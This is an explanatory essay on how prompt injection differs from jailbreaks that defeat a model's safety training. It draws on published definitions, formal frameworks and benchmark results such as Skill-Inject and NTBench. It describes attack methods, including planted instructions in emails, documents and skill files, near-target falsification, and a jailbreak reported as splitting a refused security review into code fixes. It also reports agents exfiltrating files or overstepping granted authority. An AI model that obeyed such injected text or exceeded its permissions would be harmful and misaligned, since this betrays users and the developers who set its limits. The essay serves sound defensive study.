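# How attacks that bypass a model's safety training differ from attacks that only manipulate its output

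## What are safety training and prompt injection?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing the text they are given. The companies that make them also train them to refuse some requests. After this *safety training*, a model should decline to explain how to build a bomb, whichever product it runs in. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, such as a line in a web page that gets a shopping assistant to praise one brand. Reports often describe both a successful injection and a defeat of safety training as "bypassing guardrails", even though a model would not refuse to praise a brand.

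### One stream of text

Before a model receives a conversation, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them end to end. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as one continuous stream. The stream contains the application developer's instructions, the user's messages, the contents of any file or web page the assistant has opened, and the model's own earlier replies.

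Each message in the model's input has a *role*, a label showing whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, special marker tokens open and close every message, and a short header before the content gives the role. OpenAI also has a separate developer role for the business that builds an application on the model. Other writers usually count the developer's instructions as system text and call them the system prompt.

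Role labels started as a trick that people used with GPT-3, an early model that continued whatever text it received. Around 2020, they began typing "User:" and "Assistant:" into their text so that the most likely continuation would be an answer. In 2022, ChatGPT's software began adding the labels, and users could no longer change them. A tool label came next, and later a label for the model's private reasoning. But labels are still tokens in the same stream as everything else, and nothing in the format forces a model to treat text under the tool label as information and never as an order. The model has to learn to do that, and it can misread the labels.

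### How a model learns to refuse

The older way to teach a model to refuse relies on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the kind they rated highly. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over working instructions for making a bomb, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Developers also train the model on written examples that pair a harmful request with the refusal they want. In a variant called Constitutional AI, another model rates the answers using written principles.

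With these methods the model never sees the rules. It sees examples and ratings, and has to infer the standard behind them, which OpenAI argued in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) is one reason why models still comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. The company's alternative was to teach the written policy itself:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
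2. It put the relevant safety policy into the system prompt, gave the model a request, and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. Then it deleted the policy from the record.
3. It trained the model on these records, so that the model learned both what the policy contains and how to reason about it unprompted.
4. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policies scored the answers.

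Outside researchers have built on this method. *STAR-1* (2025) uses 41,000 combinations of a request, its harm category and the policy for that category as raw material for examples that contain both reasoning and a final answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers a version in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's reasoning.

What a model should refuse is a policy decision, and OpenAI publishes its policy as the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no developer or user can override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. Safety training, as used here, concerns the hard rules. In one example from the October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a system message announces a special testing mode with every safety policy switched off. When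 a user then asks for forbidden material, the model should still refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the Spec.

### Safeguards around the model

The Spec also covers only the model. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers of a product. These are *external safeguards*, protections that a company adds around a model rather than teaching them to it in safety training. A filter may block a message before the model reads it, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) may catch a harmful answer after the model writes it, and a permission check may stop an email from being sent. A safeguard can therefore prevent harm even when the model has failed, or miss an attack that the model would have refused.

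System prompts are harder to classify because the model reads them and acts on them, but they still count as external. The Spec describes a recipe assistant that declines a question about sports news because its developer told it to deal with cooking. Without that instruction, the same model will discuss sports. But it should still refuse to help build a bomb even if the whole system prompt is removed. Deliberative alignment can turn an external policy into trained behavior. OpenAI puts the policy in the system prompt while generating training examples, and the finished model applies it without the prompt.

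### Who may give the model instructions

A model also needs a way to settle conflicts between instructions from different sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the application's developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over anything the model finds in outside content.

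A lower-ranking instruction can still be valid if it fits the higher-ranking ones. For example, a customer may ask a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, which fits the job the developer gave it, but may not turn it into a gardening helper. To teach the difference, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conversations. In some, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different roles and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In others, they planted a conflicting instruction at a lower level and trained the model to answer as though that instruction were absent, or to decline if that was impossible. For web pages, they used a cruder rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction.

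OpenAI's Model Spec has since adopted a hierarchy with more levels. Rules in the Spec that nobody can override come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by weak defaults. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the hierarchy grants it, for example when a user asks the assistant to follow the steps on a particular page. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

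Developers typically use dedicated training to teach models the hierarchy, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains, but a model can still give a low-ranking request too much weight. Because the model learns both the hierarchy and its refusals, asking whether each is inside or outside the model is not enough to distinguish them. The hierarchy leads a model to disregard an instruction because of who gave it, whereas safety training leads it to refuse a request because of what the request is for, even when the user is in good standing.

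### Injections and jailbreaks

Prompt injection targets the order of priority among a model's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) coined the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples. He based the name on SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program pastes them into its own command and runs them. Applications built on GPT-3 did much the same when they pasted a user's text after the developer's instructions. In one of Goodside's examples, the text to be translated contained an instruction, and the model followed it and printed a silly phrase. Passing commands and data to a database separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult,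 if not impossible, to build on their current architecture.

The translation case is a *direct* prompt injection if the person using the service typed the text, because the user is then attacking the developer's instructions. In another example, from the Model Spec, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions, and a pupil tries to talk it into solving a problem. Any general-purpose assistant would solve the problem on request, so a pupil who succeeds has overridden the developer's instructions without bypassing safety training.

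In an *indirect* prompt injection, the instruction sits in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) introduced the term in February 2023. The user is usually a victim and may never see the instruction. The attacker can leave it on a page for a search to pick up, send it by email, or get a user to copy and paste it unread. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on real products, including Bing's chat assistant, and listed possible harms. These include data theft and manipulated content, such as a false summary of a document or a search answer that leaves out certain sources.

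External safeguards can stop some of these attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic published results for models that operate a computer, which Willison reproduced. Claude Opus 4 prevented 71% of injection attacks without added safeguards and 89% with them. Claude Sonnet 4 prevented 69% without them and 86% with them. The higher figures reflect protection that came partly from the safeguards, not just from the models.

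A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training teaches it to refuse. According to Greshake and colleagues, the name came from users, who were applying it to ways around ChatGPT's restrictions soon after the product's release. A jailbreak can occur without a third party or any developer instructions to disobey. As Wallace and colleagues observed, it often conflicts with none of the instructions the model has received, because it has to overcome behaviour learned in training.

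Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Spec lists manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users or developers as separate sources of risk. But an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an injection, and researchers disagree about how to define the terms.

### The workshop announcement

Suppose a workshop organiser asks an assistant to turn planning notes into a public announcement. The assistant uses a tool to open the shared document containing the notes, where someone else has added a sentence addressed to the assistant. The model receives that sentence labelled as tool output, between the room booking and the list of speakers, so the sentence has no authority under the instruction hierarchy.

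A well-behaved assistant writes the announcement and doesn't act on the sentence, though it might mention the sentence to the user. OpenAI describes a similar case in the 2025 Spec, where a user pastes in an article that ends with a stray instruction to search the user's email and forward the results. In the recommended reply, the assistant does the writing task, points out the instruction, and asks whether the user meant it.

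If the attack works, the result depends on what the attacker wanted:

- The announcement gives the wrong start time, and people turn up after the workshop has ended. This is *content manipulation*. The model would have typed that same time without objection if the organiser had asked for it.
- The announcement is correct, but the assistant has also sent a private file to an outside address. This is *action hijacking*. The harm may be far worse than a wrong time, yet sending files is ordinary work for such an assistant, and it might well have sent this one if the organiser had told it to.
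- The announcement contains material that the model refuses to write when the organiser, or anyone else, asks for it plainly. This is a *safety bypass*.

The private file is the hardest of these to classify. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 Spec's explanation of what its unbreakable rules are for puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information, so a model might refuse to send certain files even if the organiser told it to. A permission check might also have blocked the email, and we would then need to find out why it didn't.

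The same sentence in the same document could produce any of these results, and in each case the model follows an instruction it should have ignored. Only the announcement containing material the model would normally refuse to produce is clearly a safety bypass. The rest of the text examines whether this claim holds.

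## How do definitions separate a safety bypass from a manipulated output?

Security agencies, researchers and companies have published definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking. Different definitions classify attacks by how the attacker's text reaches the model, where the broken rule is located, what the attacker wants, or whose instruction the model followed. They mostly agree on how to classify a user talking a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, but they differ when a stranger's email gets the same explanation out of an assistant. Some definitions provide no way to describe the email case as a safety bypass.

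### Mixed text

Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert safety filters built into the model itself, which here means its safety training. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Willison adds that an attack isn't prompt injection if nothing joins trusted text to untrusted text.

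Someone who types a forbidden request into a model with no developer's prompt may be jailbreaking it but can't be performing prompt injection. A single attack can still meet both definitions, because prompt injection is defined by how the input was put together and jailbreaking by what the attack defeats. Blue41, a security site hosted at the Belgian university KU Leuven, calls jailbreaking an attacker's goal and prompt injection a broader method that can also be used for phishing, leaking confidential data or running malicious code.

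Specialists have argued over these definitions. A writer on Learn Prompting, a teaching site, describes changing definitions after a discussion on X. Riley Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, and another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the fault to the application's design. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, David C describes developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. The model reads both as a single stream of tokens, with no such boundary. In the article's example, which is content manipulation, a recruiter uses an assistant to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction telling it to approve the application.

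David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. On this view, the damage an injection can do depends on which tools the model can use, and the remedy is to limit those tools with ordinary software. This advice is useful for hijacked actions, but the definition doesn't cover refusals, so we can't use it to determine whether an injection also bypassed one.

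### Where the rule sits

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sorts attacks by the location of the safety measure. Its *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023, updated January 2025) describes users who change their own input to get undesired content. If the measure is in the model itself, for example through fine-tuning against harmful outputs, the attack is usually called jailbreaking. If the measure relies on the system prompt, the attack is usually called prompt injection. The BSI calls this second kind of measure "instruction-tuning", a term most researchers use for a kind of training.

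Two of the BSI's examples show the difference. In one, a manufacturer instructs a chatbot to produce only harmless and factually correct output, and a user overrides the instruction to get an article of misinformation. The BSI calls this a prompt injection. In the other, the makers of an image generator have fine-tuned it to reject malicious requests, and a user still gets it to produce a misleading picture of a government minister. The BSI calls this a jailbreak. Both users attack the system they are talking to because they want to spread falsehoods.

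This is close to the distinction between external safeguards and safety training, and developers can use it to identify what to repair. But the same attack can change from an injection to a jailbreak once deliberative alignment has moved the policy it targets from the prompt into the model. A rule can also be in both the prompt and the model, in which case neither label is enough.

Alt and colleagues treat indirect injection separately, partly because it can override the user's instructions as well as the developer's. In their example, which involves no safety rule, the maker of a paid game plants an instruction in a long datasheet on a gaming forum, and a search assistant then recommends the game to teenagers who could have played similar ones for free.

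### One label inside another

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has changed how it relates jailbreaking to prompt injection. An earlier version of its prompt injection entry, *LLM01*, treated jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. Under that definition, a pupil who overrides a maths tutoring chatbot's system prompt to make it solve a problem has jailbroken it.

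OWASP (2026) replaced its list on 3 August. According to the software company Respan (2026), the new edition defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Jailbreaking is now the subset of direct injection in which the attacker specifically wants the model to violate its safety protocols. This is an improvement, because someone who alters the model's behaviour without that aim no longer counts as a jailbreaker. However, direct injection comes from the user or from someone with the user's access. If a stranger's web page causes a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, the attack is indirect, so on a strict reading it can't be a jailbreak.

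Other organisations use "jailbreak" more broadly. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, includes any attempt to make a model ignore or override its safety behaviours "and/or guardrails" and so produce what it should withhold. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* also includes attacks that change the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and lists tool use among the possible aims. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, describes jailbreak attacks as manipulated prompts designed to bypass "safety controls". Under these broad definitions, a report of a successful jailbreak might mean that the model's training failed, that a filter outside the model failed, or both.

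### A formal framework

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the most exact definitions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They argue that nobody can judge an action by its content alone. For example, deleting a file is routine if the file's owner asked for it, but it is sabotage if the agent was following instructions from a web page.

The framework applies to agents, which are models that work through a task in steps with the help of tools. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, which can be a tool call or a message to the user. The user's prompt sets an objective, $o_0$. The framework requires a space $O$ of allowed objectives, and the agent should refuse any objective outside $O$, such as creating a weapon, in every context. It also requires a set of authenticated sources, $S_{auth,t}$, which includes logged-in users but not web pages or incoming emails.

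A checker would also need facts that nobody can read directly off a neural network, so Siu and colleagues assume ideal functions, called oracles, that supply them. $H_p$ extracts the objective from the user's prompt. $I$ finds the inputs that worked as instructions for a given action, and $\mathcal{L}$ traces each of those inputs to its source. $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the steps so far serve an objective and 0 if they don't, and $H_a$ does the same for a single action. Real systems can only approximate these functions, for instance by asking another language model.

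The framework defines four properties, and an action is secure only if all of them hold:

- *Task alignment*: the user's objective is allowed and the steps so far serve it. Formally, $o_0 \in O$ and $H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$, where $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier steps.
- *Action alignment*: the action itself serves the objective, so $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$. A cooking assistant that switches on a microphone to listen for talk of ingredients is still working on recipes, but it fails here.
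- *Source authorization*: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources. The combined test makes an exception where an outside source causes an action that serves the user's objective, because people do ask assistants to follow a recipe from a website.
- *Data isolation*: information goes only where the system's permissions allow.

### Three attacks on an email summary

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise the week's customer emails. The developer's system prompt tells the assistant to leave out phone numbers.

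A jailbreak, in the framework, occurs when

$$o_0 \notin O.$$

The manager's own objective has to be forbidden, as it would be if the manager asked for weapon-making instructions and presented them as part of the summary. The manager is an authenticated user, so source authorization holds and only task alignment fails.

For a direct injection, the user explicitly asks the agent to put the user's commands above the developer's, with the result that

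$$H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_{system}) = 0,$$

where $o_{system}$ is the objective that the developer set. Here the manager tells the assistant to disregard the rule about phone numbers, and it lists them. Phone numbers are inside $O$, and a different developer might have allowed them. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent can be secure against jailbreaks and still be open to direct injection.

An indirect injection requires two failures together. For some source $s$ of an instruction that the agent followed,

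$$s \notin S_{auth,t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0.$$

In Siu and colleagues' email example, a message tells the assistant to send all customer data to an outside address. The sender is not an authenticated source, and sending the data does not help produce the summary. If permissions forbid that transfer, data isolation fails too.

An attack requires both failures, which distinguishes it from ordinary reading. A customer may write that they need a reply by Friday, and the assistant may put that deadline at the top of the summary. An outsider's sentence has then shaped the output, but in a way that serves the manager. Siu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition for not separating authenticated sources from unauthenticated ones, and warn that a defence that blocks every outside instruction would also block legitimate work.

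They find some support for their emphasis on action alignment in results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material that agents read. Two defences that check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task cut the attack success rate by 86% and 88%. Defences that only mark off outside text or repeat the user's prompt cut it by at most 28%. One of the two more effective defences, a detector of injected text, also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when no attack was under way, from 69.0% to 41.5%.

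Content manipulation is harder to classify. Suppose a supplier's email gets the assistant to report a complaint as settled when it isn't. The assistant has still written a summary, so a lenient judge would return $H_a = 1$ and find no injection. A strict judge would return 0 because a false summary doesn't serve the manager. The framework doesn't specify how strict the judge should be, so the classification depends on who is judging.

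The same difficulty arises in an example from Siu and colleagues, in which a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards a shopping assistant should use. They count this as a violation of source authorization because only the user should choose the card. But buying ingredients serves the task, so $H_a = 1$, and the case passes their combined test as long as data isolation holds. The source check is redundant in that test because it makes an exception for actions that serve the task, and the test already requires $H_a = 1$.

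The combined test can also miss direct injection, because it measures everything against the user's objective, $o_0$. The developer's objective appears only in the separate definition. When the manager asks for phone numbers and gets them, the assistant has fully served $o_0$. Only data isolation could catch the attack, and only if the permissions bar the manager from seeing the numbers.

### A forbidden request from a third party

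Now suppose that a customer's email asks for the weapon-making instructions, and the assistant adds them to the summary.

The manager wanted only a summary, so $o_0$ is still in $O$ and the condition for a jailbreak fails. The customer is not an authenticated source and the instructions don't serve the summary, so the condition for an indirect injection holds. The framework correctly classes the action as insecure. But it describes an assistant that emails customer data to a stranger the same way, even though that case might involve no refusal.

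Task alignment may fail one step later, when the weapon instructions are in the record and $H_{Tr}$ returns 0. That result would show only that the assistant had departed from the summary task, since $H_{Tr}$ would also return 0 if the assistant had started browsing flight prices.

The definitions therefore don't record the safety bypass. $H_p$ extracts an objective only from the user's prompt, and none of the conditions compares the objective in the customer's email with $O$. The obvious fix is to also extract an objective from whichever input the agent followed and check it against $O$. Siu and colleagues found that attacks documented in 87 papers each violate at least one of their four properties, but they accept that future attacks may require more properties.

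In a variation, the manager asks the assistant to carry out the request in an attached email that the manager has not read. Carrying out a colleague's request is an allowed objective. If the request is for weapon-making instructions and the assistant writes them, the action serves that objective, and the exception for outside sources applies. The action can pass every check unless someone interprets the manager's objective to include the contents of the email.

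The jailbreak condition can also be met when nothing has gone wrong. It describes only the user's request, so it holds as soon as someone asks for something forbidden, even if the assistant declines. A safety bypass requires the model to do something in response. Siu and colleagues reasonably call such a request a jailbreaking attempt, but their combined test includes the same condition, $o_0 \in O$, so it would mark a refusal as insecure.

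Siu and colleagues also leave unclear what sets the boundaries of $O$. They describe $O$ as an ideal that safety training approximates, but they also write that the model's safety alignment defines the boundaries of $O$. These two definitions differ wherever training has left a gap. If a model answers a plain question that it ought to refuse, its answer falls outside the ideal $O$ even though nobody has bypassed its safety training.

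### Two questions

Two questions cover the cases these definitions miss: whether the model obeyed someone without authority, and whether it did something it would have refused if asked directly. The answers don't depend on each other or on whether anyone calls the attack an injection or a jailbreak.

The first question works better if "authority" means only a person's standing to direct the task, regardless of what they ask for. In a broader sense, every jailbreak involves obeying someone without authority, because under OpenAI's Model Spec nobody has the authority to override the hard rules. The first question would then add nothing to the second. In the narrow sense, the manager has authority to decide what goes into a summary, even if they then ask for something terrible, but not to overrule the developer about phone numbers. The customer has no authority to direct the task.

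"Asked plainly" means that someone entitled to give instructions makes the request directly, with no attack and no developer restriction in place. Otherwise, a refusal to list phone numbers that comes only from the system prompt would be mistaken for an effect of safety training. Testers can make the comparison in several ways, but they first have to decide what the request was, and disagreements about that can matter a great deal.

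In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. According to statements collected by Willison, Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had seen the White House's report, said researchers gave Fable code containing known or planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris said the model was working as intended, while Anthropic called this a potential jailbreak, though a narrow one.

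The first question is easy to answer because the researchers were ordinary users giving instructions about their own task. The second can't be answered until someone specifies whether they wanted a list of security flaws or repaired code. If they wanted the list, Fable refused the plain request and then supplied much of the same information under another name, which looks like a safety bypass. If they wanted repaired code, they asked for it plainly and Fable never refused.

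For the email summary, the four combinations are:

| | It would have complied if asked plainly | It would have refused if asked plainly |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed someone with authority | Ordinary use: the manager gets a summary | Jailbreak by the user: the manager gets weapon-making instructions |
| The model obeyed someone without authority | Content manipulation or action hijacking: a supplier's email falsifies the summary or gets a file sent | Injection and safety bypass together: a customer's email puts weapon-making instructions in the summary |

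## How can an injection change the output without defeating safety training?

An instruction in a supplier's email can falsify a summary without defeating the model's safety training. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests based on their content, and an instruction to report a complaint as settled doesn't resemble a question about bomb-making. Assistants routinely write that complaints are settled, and it is usually true. If the model doesn't apply the instruction hierarchy, it puts a false sentence in the summary, but its refusals are no weaker. If the manager then asked for weapon-making instructions, we would still expect the model to decline.

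A wrong date in an announcement or an extra payment from a bank account also looks harmless as text, and only someone who knows what the user wanted can tell that it is wrong.

### Where the harm lies

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) explains this by distinguishing content harm from action harm. Content harm, written $h_c(\text{out}(a))$, depends only on $\text{out}(a)$, the text the model emits. For example, instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whoever asked for them. Developers can therefore label examples of harmful text, train a model to recognise it, and prevent the harm by getting the model to withhold it.

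Action harm depends on whether the authority an action uses, $\text{auth}(a)$, stays within the authority the user granted, $A$. The action goes too far when $\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$. Siu and colleagues similarly noted that deleting a file can be routine or sabotage, depending on who asked for it. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from an outside source.

Li and Zhao turn this into three conditions. Each equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

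$$C(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ accomplishes } i] \quad \text{(competence)}$$

$$R(a) = \mathbf{1}[\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A] \quad \text{(restraint)}$$

$$B(a) = \mathbf{1}[\neg\,\text{adv}(a)] \quad \text{(resistance)}$$

Here $i$ is what the user really wants, and $\text{adv}(a)$ means that the action $a$ carries out either a malicious request or an instruction injected through an untrusted channel. Under this definition, an action is safe only if all three conditions hold.

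Agents can use more authority than they need even without an attack. In earlier tests that Li and Zhao cite, agents doing ordinary work stayed within the authority they needed throughout the task in under 15% of requests. Measuring only refusals would miss this excess, because the agent completes the task and has no reason to refuse it.

The conditions work less well for telling a manipulated output from a safety bypass. Applied to the workshop announcement from the first section, they give these scores:

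| Result | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The announcement gives the wrong start time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The announcement is correct, but the assistant also sends a private file to a stranger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The announcement contains material the model normally refuses to write | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The private file stands out because it fails on restraint, but the wrong start time and the forbidden material get identical scores. Resistance covers both malicious requests and injected instructions, so it combines two questions: who gave the instruction, and whether the model would normally refuse it. To separate these questions, we would have to add $h_c$ or test what the model does when someone asks plainly.

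The wrong start time doesn't fit neatly under either kind of harm. The assistant has the authority to write an announcement, so restraint holds. But "11 a.m." isn't harmful as text either, and it is false only by comparison with the planning notes. Some of Li and Zhao's examples of content harm are similar. They include leaked secrets, but you can't tell from a phone number alone that its owner wanted it kept private. Much content manipulation is harmful because of how the text relates to the facts, and in the workshop case the assistant has those facts in the planning notes.

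### Is the information really missing?

Li and Zhao go much further, arguing that the model's input doesn't contain the user's intent or the authority granted, so no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe. In their view, such training can only teach the model to react to surface features that happen to accompany attacks. They conclude that software outside the model should check each action against an explicit set of permissions.

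I think the argument confuses the model's output with its input. A deletion command alone doesn't show whether the user authorised it, but the model also reads the system prompt, the user's request and the role labels. A request for an announcement implies permission to write one, but not to email files to strangers, and the tool label shows that the planted sentence came from the document, not the organiser. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of information to train models on the instruction hierarchy.

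Li and Zhao consider a role for untrusted input, but object that someone would have to identify the malicious content in advance, and that one defence of this type did worse in deployment than no defence. The first objection seems wrong for most cases, because software that opens a web page can label all the text from it untrusted, whether or not any of it is malicious. The second objection is based on one defence, so it doesn't show that every defence of that type must fail.

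*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that models can use written information about authority. The researchers planted instructions in *skills*, files that teach an agent how to do a type of task and that users often download from strangers. Many of the planted instructions were ambiguous. For example, uploading a copy of every edited document to a server could be a company's backup routine or a way of stealing its files. For each ambiguous instruction, the researchers wrote one policy that permitted the action and another that forbade it, and put one of them in the system prompt or the nearest equivalent.

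An agent that used the policy perfectly would carry out every permitted action and no forbidden one. Ten of the eleven models in the full results carried out the planted action more often when the policy permitted it, by 6 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.2 did so in 21.6% of cases when the action was permitted and 6.5% when it was forbidden. Gemini 3 Flash did so far more often in both conditions, at 85.6% and 56.8%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which carried out 1.4% of the permitted actions and 7.2% of the forbidden ones. In examples that Schmotz and colleagues reproduce, it described the permission itself as part of the attack.

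Models therefore have the information but use it poorly. That is still a decent reason to check permissions outside the model, even if training helps. Other facts are missing unless someone writes them down, such as whether a particular server belongs to the company. Role labels are also less helpful with skills, because a skill consists entirely of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Labeling the whole file as outside content doesn't identify which line the agent should ignore.

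Without a clear statement of authority, an agent may judge an action by whether it looks like part of the job. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports results that fit this. An agent running Qwen was vulnerable to 87.2% of attacks meant to gain initial access, which tended to look like routine local setup, compared with 56.2% of attacks meant to cause damage and 38.5% of those meant to send data out. The study attributes the 38.5% figure to the agent recognising network-heavy commands as outside the scope of a local coding task. Not every agent does this, since Gemini was vulnerable to 95.5% of the attempts to send data out in the same tests.

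### Attacks that stay close to the right answer

If models reject whatever looks off-task, an attacker could do better by asking for something that looks on-task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called NTBench (Near-Target Benchmark). Its opening example is also a workshop announcement. One attacker wants the assistant to abandon the announcement and print an unrelated word, while another only wants it to include a false start time. A model that blocks the first attack may still include the false time.

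They define the near targets for a task as

$$\{\,y : d(y, y_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\,\} \cap \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an acceptable answer, $d$ measures how far another answer $y$ differs from it, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of incorrect or harmful outcomes, so a correct answer in different words doesn't count. In practice, the researchers never computed $d$ or enforced $\epsilon$. They had a language model propose small changes to a legitimate answer, then used automatic checks and human validation to confirm that the changed answers were wrong or harmful.

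The benchmark has one track for incorrect targets and one for harmful targets. For comparison, the researchers also ran attacks with fixed targets from existing benchmarks, such as advertising an unrelated product. They tested seven models on ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The datasets cover question answering, extracting facts, summarising and completing code, and the agents' tasks include banking, travel, shopping and managing code on GitHub.

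The researchers fixed the attacks beforehand and used the same ones on every model, with up to three attempts per sample in each track. An attack counted as successful only if the specified error appeared with the injection and did not appear in a run without it. This excluded mistakes the model would have made anyway. The attack success rate is the share of samples in which at least one attempt worked.

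On the language tasks, a system message told the models that tool data was untrusted. Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, received the documents through its own untrusted role. The models therefore had at least some of the information about provenance that Li and Zhao describe as missing. These are the overall success rates on language tasks:

| Model | Fixed targets | Incorrect targets | Harmful targets |
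|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

The success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for incorrect targets than for fixed targets, and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher for harmful ones. The extra attempts don't explain this, because for every model, one attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at fixed targets.

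GPT-5.6 Sol almost never produced the attackers' fixed targets, but they got it to make a specified error in a third of the samples. The gap was largest in code completion, where the attack success rate was 0.0% for fixed targets, 56.6% for incorrect targets and 49.5% for harmful ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B was also vulnerable despite its specialised training. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on incorrect targets, while Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on harmful ones, so the choice of target can change which model appears safest.

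The agents showed the same general pattern. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.5% to 5.9% of the time with fixed targets, 7.5% to 32.4% with incorrect targets, and 2.8% to 12.8% with harmful ones. On AgentDyn, success rates reached 43.4% with incorrect targets and 21.1% with harmful ones. These comparisons are rougher than the language results because the researchers measured success differently for different targets. For near targets that involved a tool, they checked whether the agent called the right tool with the attacker's values. For fixed targets, they used the original benchmarks' checks on what had changed in the test environment.

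I'm cautious about concluding that closeness to the right answer causes the difference, because the near-target attacks also used different instructions, written for the particular task. Gong and colleagues accept that their results don't show that an attacker with one fixed aim would succeed more often by disguising it as a near target. But the results do show that a low success rate on the usual fixed targets is a poor guide to whether someone can falsify the answer.

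We also can't be sure that the model followed an instruction. If a sentence in a document gives a different start time, the model could treat it as an instruction or mistake it for a fact, and the announcement would be the same. The judge in the language tasks, itself a language model, checked only whether the response contained the attacker's change. Human experts agreed with it in 91% to 93% of the cases they checked, but they were answering the same question. The difference hardly matters to a user who arrives an hour late, but it matters to someone trying to repair the model, because training it to ignore instructions in documents won't necessarily stop it from relying on false statements there.

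### What NTBench counts as harmful

Gong and colleagues counted a target as harmful if it would cause a concrete bad consequence in at least one of seven categories, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. The categories include unauthorised payments, damaged data, substantively incorrect information, and help with fraud and malware. They didn't select targets that models normally refuse, so the harmful track isn't specifically a test of safety training.

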